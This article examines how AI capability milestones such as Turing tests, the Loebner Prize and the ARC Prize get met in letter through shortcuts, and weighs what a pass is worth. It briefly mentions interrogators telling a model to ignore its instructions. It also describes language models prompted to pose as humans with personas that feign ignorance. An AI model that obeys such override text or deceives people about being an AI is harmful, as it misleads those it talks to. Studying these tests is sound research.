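# AI capability milestones met in letter by routine engineering

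## What it means to meet a milestone only in letter

In November 1991, five of ten judges at a contest in Boston's Computer Museum mistook a computer program for a human. Joseph Weintraub had entered his program under the topic "whimsical conversation", so a reply that made no sense could pass for whimsy. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, called this a loophole in the rules and thought Weintraub deserved to win.

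A capability milestone is a stated condition that people agree to treat as a sign that an AI system has reached some ability. It is usually called a threshold if meeting it triggers an obligation or an action. The *target capability* is the ability the milestone is meant to detect, and the *criteria* are the written, checkable conditions that stand in for it. In Boston, the target was humanlike conversation, but the criteria measured only how human each program seemed to ten members of the public after a few minutes of typing.

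A system meets a milestone *in letter* when it fulfils the criteria, whether or not it has the target capability. A *shortcut* is a way to fulfil the criteria with known techniques and without that capability. If the system lacks the capability, the result is a *false alarm*, as with Weintraub's program. The opposite of a false alarm is a *miss*, in which some system has the capability but the criteria remain unfulfilled.

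### What follows from a pass

Milestones serve four main purposes, the mildest of which is to settle forecasting questions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks when the first "weakly general AI" system will appear. By July 2026 about 1,800 people had answered, with a median date in September 2027. Once an adjudicator (the person or body that decides whether a milestone has been met) rules that a system qualifies, the question closes and the forecasters get their scores. Anyone who used the forecast for planning will probably treat the event as having happened.

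A prize adds money and publicity, while a legal threshold creates duties and can do so without anyone testing the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP).

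Companies also bind themselves to capability thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy, in the 2025 wording quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defined a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, that indicates more risk under the existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones once a model reaches it. One threshold was the ability to do, without human help, the whole job of a junior researcher who works for Anthropic only remotely.

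### Why criteria are needed, and why they are too narrow

The last example names an ability but includes no test for it. A threshold can take this form, but someone must then judge whether it has been met, and the people with the best view of the evidence may have a financial stake in the answer. Contestants also need to know beforehand what wins, and regulated firms need to know what triggers their duties. Criteria are also needed because nobody can observe an ability directly and can only infer it from performances.

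Psychologists worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed tests of qualities that no single measurement adequately defines. In their example, an experimenter can measure hunger by the hours since an animal last ate, but someone who takes hunger to mean a need of the tissues will not accept this as equivalent, because the hours don't reflect how much energy the animal has spent. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a test supports claims about the underlying quality, or "construct". Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the term to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its score is evidence about the ability in question.

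A checkable condition always falls short partly because it is a sample. Any test contains a finite number of tasks from a much larger set, and the choice of tasks is rarely neutral. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a language model will perform on calculations with large ones. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls this fault construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test leaves out part of what it should cover.

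Messick also describes a fault that closely matches meeting a milestone only in letter, which he calls "construct-irrelevant easiness". Something about the task lets some people answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the quality being tested. For example, a musician who has practiced a piece for years will play it beautifully in a sight-reading test. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant difficulty, is a common source of misses. It occurs when, for instance, a history test demands so much reading that a poor reader who knows the history fails. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a special format, which can cause a model that knows the answer to fail.

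Their review covered 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests labelled as measuring the same ability rank the models alike. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, tests of different abilities ranked the models about as similarly as tests of the same ability did. That could mean that a strong model tends to be strong at everything, but it still makes a high score on a "reasoning" test poor evidence of reasoning in particular. BBQ-accuracy, a score from a test of social bias, agreed better with the reasoning tests than with the other bias tests.

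None of this makes intuition more reliable than a written test. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly matched what felt hot. The readings proved more consistent than touch, physicists found a theory that explained them, and people now trust the thermometer over touch when the two disagree. Criteria for AI milestones can come to be trusted in the same way, so the complaint that a machine passed but "doesn't really" have the ability needs separate support. But few AI milestones are backed by a theory comparable to the kinetic theory of heat. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that most of the capabilities people now want to test cannot be straightforwardly turned into a benchmark.

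### Goodhart's law

A narrow test may work well enough while nobody is trying to beat it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) identify four ways this happens. They write G for the goal and M for the measurable proxy, and suppose that someone selects whatever scores above a cutoff c on M.

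In the *regressional* variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy M is the goal G plus noise. Selecting for high M also selects for high noise, so G will on average be lower than M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. When many teams try for a milestone, the first to reach it is likely to have had some luck, or a system that happens to suit the test.

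The *extremal* variant is harder to foresee. Here the link between proxy and goal holds in the range where people observed it and breaks outside that range. A wind gauge, for example, may read correctly up to its design speed and too low above it. Most tests that AI milestones borrow from human life have this weakness, because the link between passing and ability was observed in people. A person who passes a hard exam can usually do many other things too, but we can't tell from human results whether the same is true of a program that searches through millions of candidate answers.

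*Causal* Goodhart effects arise when someone intervenes on the system and so changes what the proxy tracks. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, two tests that used to agree will agree less. In the *adversarial* variant, another party pursuing its own aims weakens the link between the proxy and the goal. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The adversary need not be malicious, and can be a contestant who wants the prize and reads the rules closely or a company that would like to announce a result.

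### Cheating, leaked questions and mistakes

A low-effort route to a milestone differs from cheating because it stays within the rules. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who alters grades, which changes the metric without changing what students learn, and no honest reading of the rules permits that.

Leaked test data are a separate problem. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a strong benchmark score indicates a wider ability only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts that the benchmark is about. A leak breaks the first condition, while a shortcut breaks the second and can do so even on questions no one has seen before. Honest errors, such as a wrong answer key or an adjudicator's misreading of a clause, are another separate problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026)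 treats leaks, gaming and labeling errors as problems of a benchmark's reliability, and notes that users care instead about whether the system can do mathematics.

Rechecking the result is a good way to tell routine engineering from a leak, a grading mistake or cheating. Fresh questions will usually expose a leak, another grader will catch a mistake, and the records may reveal cheating. A system that met the milestone through routine engineering will pass these checks because it can do what the criteria required. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on what a system can do, but warns that it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. Routine engineering leaves that lower bound sound, though lower than people assume, while a leak or cheating puts it in doubt.

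The borders between these categories are not perfectly sharp. Messick classes the over-rehearsed musician under irrelevant easiness whether the familiarity was deliberate or accidental, so in his scheme a leak and a shortcut are closely related. A developer who trains a model on a hundred thousand imitations of the test questions has leaked nothing, but has still changed what the test measures.

### How much a pass is worth

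How far should a pass change anyone's mind? The answer depends on a comparison between two chances: that a system with the target capability would pass, and that a system without it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states the rule in terms of odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation:

odds after the pass = odds before × (chance of passing with the capability ÷ chance of passing without it)

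The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the pass is no evidence at all, however hard the test looked.

Suppose an observer thinks it 20% likely that a system has the capability, or odds of 1 to 4. A system with the capability would pass 90% of the time, and one without it only 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 2 = 45, so a pass raises the odds to 45 to 4, or about 92%. If someone then finds an easy way to pass without the capability, and the 2% becomes 50%, the ratio drops to 1.8. A pass now raises the odds from 1 to 4 to only 1.8 to 4, or about 31%.

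Counting the systems gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such systems, 200 have the capability, and 180 of those pass. Of the 800 without it, 16 pass in the first case and 400 in the second. Capable systems therefore account for 180 of 196 passes in the first case and 180 of 580 in the second.

| Chance of passing without the capability | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 2.5% |
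| 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 22.5% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 31% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

A test with a well-known shortcut can still be useful for ruling systems out, as the right-hand column shows. Even if 50% of systems without the capability pass, a fail lowers the probability that a system has it from 20% to about 5%. This holds only if capable systems nearly always pass.

The reasoning also holds outside Bayesian statistics. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) argues from the rival tradition and sets a "severity requirement": data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have shown it false if it were false. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies likelihood ratios to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. If an attack works 90% of the time on safe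 and unsafe models alike, its result does not help the tester tell which kind of model it is.

In real disputes, the chance of passing the test without the capability is hard to estimate. A baseline, the result a simple or older method gets on the same test, gives a first estimate, and if the baseline passes, the dispute is mostly settled. But baselines only test methods that somebody has already thought of. Two people can agree on every result so far and still disagree about what a pass shows, because one expects that an undiscovered trick could pass the test and the other doesn't.

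The number of attempts also matters. Many milestones are about when the *first* system will pass, and people want to use the answer to learn whether any system has the capability yet. If 35 teams all lack the capability but each has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

### How a sound threshold decays

The chance of passing without the capability also usually rises over time. Developers get more computing power and write better harnesses, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores notes, offers tools and carries out the model's actions. More teams try, and the published criteria tell them all what to aim at. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which covers offensive hacking ability, points out that any threshold without a stated compute budget is implicitly permissive at higher compute.

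If the 2% for the strict test in the table's first row doubles every year and the other figures stay the same, the belief that a pass would justify falls from 92% to 85% after one year, then to 74%, 58% and 41% over the next three, even though the wording of the threshold hasn't changed.

However, the same progress also makes it more likely that systems have the real ability. If an observer's belief that a system has it has risen from 20% to 50% by the time the system passes, the pass raises that belief to about 64%, even if a shortcut lets systems without the ability pass half the time. Most of that belief was there before the test, since the pass added only 14 points.

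Messick called validity "an evolving property" and validation a continuing process, which seems to understate how much AI thresholds need revising. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any rule setting a threshold for audits leave room to change it, because the field moves so fast. It defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition moves with the field, but it still relies on the benchmarks to determine which systems are ahead.

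## The Loebner Prize and later Turing tests

The organizers of the Boston contest billed it as the first real staging of a test that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that people could answer by observation. He started from a parlor game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to pass as the woman, and she tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

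*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) interprets that comparison as the criterion for passing. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast and not part of the criterion, though people have often confused the two.

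Turing argued that we credit other people with intelligence because of how they behave, above all in conversation, so we should do the same for a machine whose conversation is indistinguishable from theirs. Passing the test would be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. The argument depends on the interrogator being free to ask about anything.

### The 1991 contest

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theater equipment, founded the prize, and a committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent almost two years planning the first contest. According to Shieber, who served as a referee, the committee knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test and changed the rules to give the programs a chance. Each program and each human had a single announced topic. Judges had to stay on that topic and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited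 ten judges with no special expertise in computing through a newspaper job advertisement.

Six programs entered. Four humans were supposed to compete with them, but rented computers failed, so only two humans took part. The organizers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines. Each judge then ranked all eight contestants from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

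On average, the judges ranked both humans above every program. They mistook a program for a human in eight of their 60 verdicts on programs. Five of those verdicts were on Weintraub's program, two on one that discussed troubled relationships, and one on a simulated seven-year-old. Weintraub won $1,500. One newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel". Weintraub advertised the program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue.

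Weintraub's winning program used methods from ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1965. ELIZA looks for keywords and repeats the user's sentences with the pronouns changed. When a judge wrote about being ready for some fun, Weintraub's program asked why the judge needed to say so. Its replies often had garbled grammar. But "whimsical conversation" is a style rather than a subject, so judges could not treat any answer as wrong, and they could mistake an accidentally apt reply for wit.

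Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of its conversations did no better than chance at telling it from real patients, plausibly because disconnected and unresponsive replies are typical of paranoia. Weizenbaum mocked the result by proposing a model of an autistic patient that never answered, and so could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

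The ban on trickery also protected the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have identified his own entry as a program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether it came back later, or ask the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

The other concessions helped the programs too. Computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people, but the committee had excluded experts from judging. Shorter conversations gave programs less time to repeat themselves. The scoring favoured the machines as well. The committee had told judges that at least two of the participants were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were, so any judge who mistook a human for a machine also had to label a machine as human. The contest's director, Robert Epstein, conceded that this could have forced two of the errors.

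Judges also mistook humans for computers. Three of them thought Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, was a computer, and at least one thought so because she seemed to know more than a human could.

### Springs on shoes

Shieber objects to more than the prize's rules. He asks the reader to imagine a prize founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, for the highest human-powered flight. The committee must hold a contest and name a winner every year. The first winner uses springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, so everybody else builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has hardly advanced. Shieber aims this last detail at Epstein, who had concluded from the Boston contest that little had happened in AI in the twenty-five years since ELIZA.

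The real Kremer Prize worked much better. The industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight, and Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber attributes the success to the prize's clear purpose, since nobody was then trying to build such aircraft, and to a task just beyond the technology of the day. Aerodynamics, anatomy and materials science were already advanced enough that the winners needed no new basic discovery. The wording probably helped too, though Shieber makes less of it, because nobody can fly a half-mile figure-eight on springs.

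The Loebner committee restricted the topic to make the test easier while still measuring conversation. Shieber thinks this confused a domain with a task. Finance is a domain, whereas withdrawing money from an account is a task. Restricting the domain need not make the task easier. A calculating machine that only had to multiply even numbers, for example, would be no easier to build. A natural conversation about Washington, D.C. can turn to crime, architecture or the marmosets in the zoo, and following it takes nearly every ability that open conversation takes. In Boston, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not agree whether the question was about Shakespeare. The programs therefore faced almost all of Turing's problem and, with no means of solving it, could only fake conversation.

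Restricting the task makes it feasible, but engineers then find tricks specific to it. As evidence, Shieber cites the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of US government-sponsored text-processing contests in which entrants moved over the years from sophisticated language analysis to spotting keywords and filling in templates. He concludes that any test of this kind will either be beyond every contestant or reward tricks that have little to do with intelligence. He would have preferred a committee that rewarded important discoveries, as the Nobel committees do.

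### The contest without its restrictions

The next contest bore him out. In 1992 only three programs entered, and Weintraub's won again, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

From 1995 the organizers let judges talk about anything, which prevented programs from using Weintraub's shortcut and made the test too hard. Temtsin and colleagues report that conversations lasted from 5 to 25 minutes, depending on the contest, and that the best entrant each year received a bronze medal. Nobody won the $25,000 silver medal, which required a program to fool half the judges, or the $100,000 gold. The contest has ended, but Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" includes the silver medal's terms as one condition.

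*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) cites a 2012 survey which found that entrants still relied largely on pre-written responses and simple rules. The paper also notes that the prize ended in 2019, just as large language models were emerging. The advance that made humanlike conversation possible came from general research on predicting text, and twenty-eight years of contests gave almost no sign of it.

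In June 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, as *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) recounts. The organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They had treated Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time as a pass mark, so the program needed to fool only 30% of the judges. Like PARRY, the program had a persona that helped excuse its failings. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to forgive both its English and its ignorance. Unlike Weintraub's topic, this persona didn't make the program impossible to catch, and two thirds of the judges caught it, but it made enough of them lenient for the program to reach the pass mark.

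### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Language models first did well in tests where a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Judges in that format can be wrong simply because they assume that most partners are people. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, therefore returned to the three-party format. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds an experiment with longer conversations.

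The participants were 126 students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a human and an AI system for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the human. Interrogators could raise any topic and ask trick questions. A system passed if they did no better than chance.

The systems included the language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. Both sets told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The longer set also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A version of ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona served as baselines. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine.

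| System | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

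Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human in 73% of games overall. Without the persona, they chose it in 36% of games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA's 23%.

Jones and Bergen had picked the persona and the two main models because these had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. Picking the best of many attempts usually inflates a result, but it probably did not here, because they then tested the winners on new participants, with preregistered hypotheses.

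### Whether the models took a shortcut

The persona looks a lot like Goostman's. Temtsin and colleagues quote the prompt from an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, which told GPT-4 that it was "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and "pretty bad at math". In the 2025 games, 61% of conversations included small talk, while only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried stock tricks such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Weintraub had named typing nonsense as a method in 1991, and the rules now allowed it, but few people thought of it.

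Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail but not pass, because in each game it has to seem more human than a real person. This seems too strong, because interrogators judge both the model and the person against their idea of how machines write. A model that uses slang and admits ignorance may seem more human than an articulate person for that reason alone. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

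The ELIZA baseline is better evidence for the models. If careless judging were enough to explain the result, ELIZA should have come close to 50% too. In the 15-minute games it fell to 17%, while GPT-5 with the persona won 59%. The methods that fooled five of ten judges in Boston no longer work when judges can ask what they like and compare the program with a person. But the baseline can only rule out those older methods, and the persona might be a new way of fooling judges.

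Stricter tests have given mixed results. Rahimov and colleagues object that Jones and Bergen's participants had no financial reason to judge well and alternated between the roles of interrogator and witness. In their stricter version, each person kept one role, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus if the interrogator found the machine. An off-the-shelf model that passed a two-minute test with a single chat window failed this one. Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit, and only one of 37 interrogators mistook the machine for the human. However, they tested GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023. The newer GPT-4o also did badly in Jones and Bergen's games when it had no persona.

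A newer model has since passed without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and expected the language to reveal that GPT-5.2 was a machine. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Twenty-three verdicts relied on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only two of those were correct. The sample is small enough that judges in general could be right about twice as often as they are wrong. The model was also told to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

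The Finnish study also bears on Bergen's remark to UC San Diego, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it for a suitable prompt. It proposed an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, sometimes answers evasively and is not always consistent, so no human had to devise a persona like PARRY's for it.

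Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the target capability. If the target is humanlike conversation, the 2025 pass was mostly real, because GPT-4.5 could hold a conversation and the persona mainly changed its manner. Weintraub's program could not hold a conversation at all, and its topic hid that. It is reasonable to conclude that some language models can pass for a human stranger in a text chat of five to fifteen minutes, at least when the other person has no training in spotting them.

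The result is much weaker evidence of intelligence, which Turing meant the test to measure. A test on which GPT-4.5 without a persona scores about the same as a 1960s chatbot is not measuring intelligence. Knowledge even counts against a contestant, since interrogators were especially accurate when they identified the human by something that person did not know. The judge who took Clay for a computer in 1991 also treated knowledge as a sign of a machine, though computers at the time did not yet justify that inference. A model without a persona can now fail the test by being visibly too capable.

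Shieber argued that a Turing test was either too hard to pass or too easy to trick, and for about thirty years he was right. Language models then made an open-ended test feasible, but by then conversation was no longer a good proxy for the rest of human intelligence.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set much stricter terms in *Bet 1*, staking $20,000, payable to charity, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet that one would, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet against him. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

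The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) call for three judges, three human contestants and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four contestants for two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the contestants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat on the three-member committee that picks the judges. The committee's main duty is to write detailed rules that deter cheating.

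These terms remove several weaknesses of the Boston contest. Two hours allow far more probing than seven minutes, the topic is unrestricted, and Kapor's side can press for expert judges. The terms also kept Goostman from settling the bet, as The Daily Dot explained at the time. Kurzweil, who would have gained from a generous reading, found the program unconvincing and expected a long period of doubtful claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

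The rules let every contestant invent a life story, so a computer could still adopt a persona that excuses its mistakes. With only three judges, it could also fool most of them by luck. If each judge had a 70% chance of recognizing the computer, it would still fool at least two of them about 22% of the time. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't state how many the computer must pass. If one were enough, the chance of fooling at least two judges in at least one trial would rise to about 52%, although the ranking condition would lower the chance of passing. The foundation can limit the number of attempts by refusing to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

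As of December 2026, there is no public report of an official session or of a concession by Kapor, so the bet appears to be open. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.

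## The ARC Prize and its limits on brute force

In a Turing test, human judges decide what counts as intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, considered such tests useless for driving progress and instead proposed a set of puzzles with fixed answers, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It is now called ARC-AGI-1 because harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026. In 2024 Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize, an annual contest that pays for high scores. Its organizers also keep a leaderboard for commercial models.

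Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 contains a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the whole output grid, with the right size and every cell correct. In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves toward a blue one until they touch. A version with a single row might look like this, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

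| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | · B · · R | · B R · · |
| Test | R · · B · | ? |

The first example also fits the rule "move red three cells to the right", but the second excludes it, so the answer is · · R B ·.

The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only notions that people have from birth or very early childhood, such as objects, small numbers and symmetry. Chollet found that people could solve most of them without practice, while no machine-learning method of the time seemed able to make progress.

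### Bought skill

Chollet's case for the puzzles starts from chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that playing chess well required the full range of human reasoning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but researchers learned almost nothing from it about human thought. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be able to learn, but developers can give a machine the same skill without making it able to learn.

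Developers can make a program skilled at a task by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's engineers did. They can also supply so much training data that the program has already met something close to every situation. Chollet points out that a lookup table, which matches each new situation to the nearest stored one, could "solve" any video game if the data were unlimited. OpenAI trained a system on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play, and it beat top players. Within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

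In Chollet's terms, the developers in both cases "buy" the skill. He defines intelligence instead as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. ARC is meant to measure this efficiency, and a score is evidence of it only if the puzzles are new to both the system and its developers. Chollet therefore made 1,000 distinct puzzles, mostly by hand, and kept 200 of them private.

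He did not claim that this was enough. With only 1,000 puzzles, some would probably overlap, and he had no data on whether success at ARC predicted success at anything else. He planned public contests partly to get contestants to look for shortcuts, and he expected them to find any shortcut quickly.

### Three kinds of search

The first contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. The winner, who competed as Icecuber, wrote a library of grid operations by hand. For each puzzle, the program tried out chains of these operations, kept the chains that reproduced the example outputs, and applied them to the test grid. It did no learning and ran fast enough to finish within the contest's time limit. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 39% on the public puzzles, which anyone could study, so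 scores from different test sets can't be compared directly.

The organizers later pooled the 2020 entries, which all used some form of brute-force program search, and found that together they had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. No single team came near that figure, but it means that programmers could solve about half the test by guessing which operations the puzzles would need.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replaced the hand-written library with a language model. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, then chose among them by how well they reproduced the puzzle's examples. The prompts contained worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the model could revise some of its programs. The method scored 50% on the public test set. Greenblatt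 at first called this the state of the art, but the claim was qualified in later comments on the post because an earlier system had a comparable public score, though that system may have been overfitted to those puzzles.

A reader on Redwood Research's blog objected that thousands of programs per answer looked more like luck than reasoning, and wanted to see fewer than 500. If a model writes a correct program only once in 8,000 attempts on average, then 8,000 attempts will include at least one correct program about 63% of the time. Sampling can therefore solve a puzzle that the model very rarely gets right, but only if the model has some ability to begin with. A typical grid has about 90 cells and ten possible colors, which allows 10<sup>90</sup> different answers, so blind guessing would never find the right one. GPT-4o got 5% when it simply answered the puzzles, which means most of the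 50% came from the search, but the search needed the model's suggestions.

OpenAI announced the third result in December 2024. It had trained its model o3, which reasons at length before answering, on ARC's public training puzzles. Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7% on a "semi-private" set within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 per puzzle, which implies about $3,400 for the more expensive one, and later raised its estimates roughly tenfold. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

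In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet describes earlier language models as stores of small programs that they fetch and apply, so they cannot handle new tasks. He thought o3 was more than brute force and could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model could. Even so, the last 12 percentage points of o3's score took 172 times as much compute as the first 76, as one would expect if the extra points came mainly from more search.

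### The rules of the prize

o3's more expensive run met the 85% score required for the ARC Prize's Grand Prize, but the rules excluded it. Contestants submit a program, which the organizers run on puzzles that nobody outside the organization has seen. The program has no internet access, so it can't use a commercial model or send the puzzles to anyone. It also has to finish on limited hardware, which for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 meant four mid-range graphics processors for twelve hours. Winners must publish their code, and in 2024 the top-scoring team, MindsAI, gave up its prize money by declining to do so.

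Companies won't hand over their best models to run offline, so ARC Prize tests these separately on the semi-private puzzles. This testing sends the puzzles to the companies' servers, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the puzzles could leak as a result. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots these models' scores against their cost per task, so that readers can see when a developer has used an enormous amount of search to get a high score.

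Independent testing seems very important. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems scored 10 to 20 points lower on private puzzles than on public ones, and that only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores. Systems tested on fewer than 100 puzzles averaged 65.6%, while those tested on more averaged 38.8%.

The limits on computing power apply only while a system is solving the puzzles. They don't restrict what happens beforehand, when developers can use both of the methods Chollet described for raising a system's skill. He had wanted a test for which nobody could generate training data at will, and in 2019 hand-made puzzles seemed to guarantee this. Language models can now help produce similar puzzles in bulk. The team NVARC won the 2025 contest with a model it had trained on synthetic puzzles, and ARC Prize lists its score as 24.0% at $0.20 per task.

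Programs that rely on hand-written knowledge can cost even less to run. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a search program with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-placed team of 2025 had scored about the same on the private puzzles. No realistic spending limit would exclude such a program. Only the hidden puzzles guard against hand-written knowledge of this kind, and only if they differ enough from the public ones.

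### ARC-AGI-2

The second version came out in 2025 and kept the format. Its puzzles combine more rules and are more complex, and the designers chose them to resist systems that had beaten the first version with computing power. They also tested people, and kept only evaluation puzzles that at least two had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives scores for the same systems on the semi-private sets of both versions:

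| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber's search program, 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects, winners of the 2024 prize | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, as released, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |

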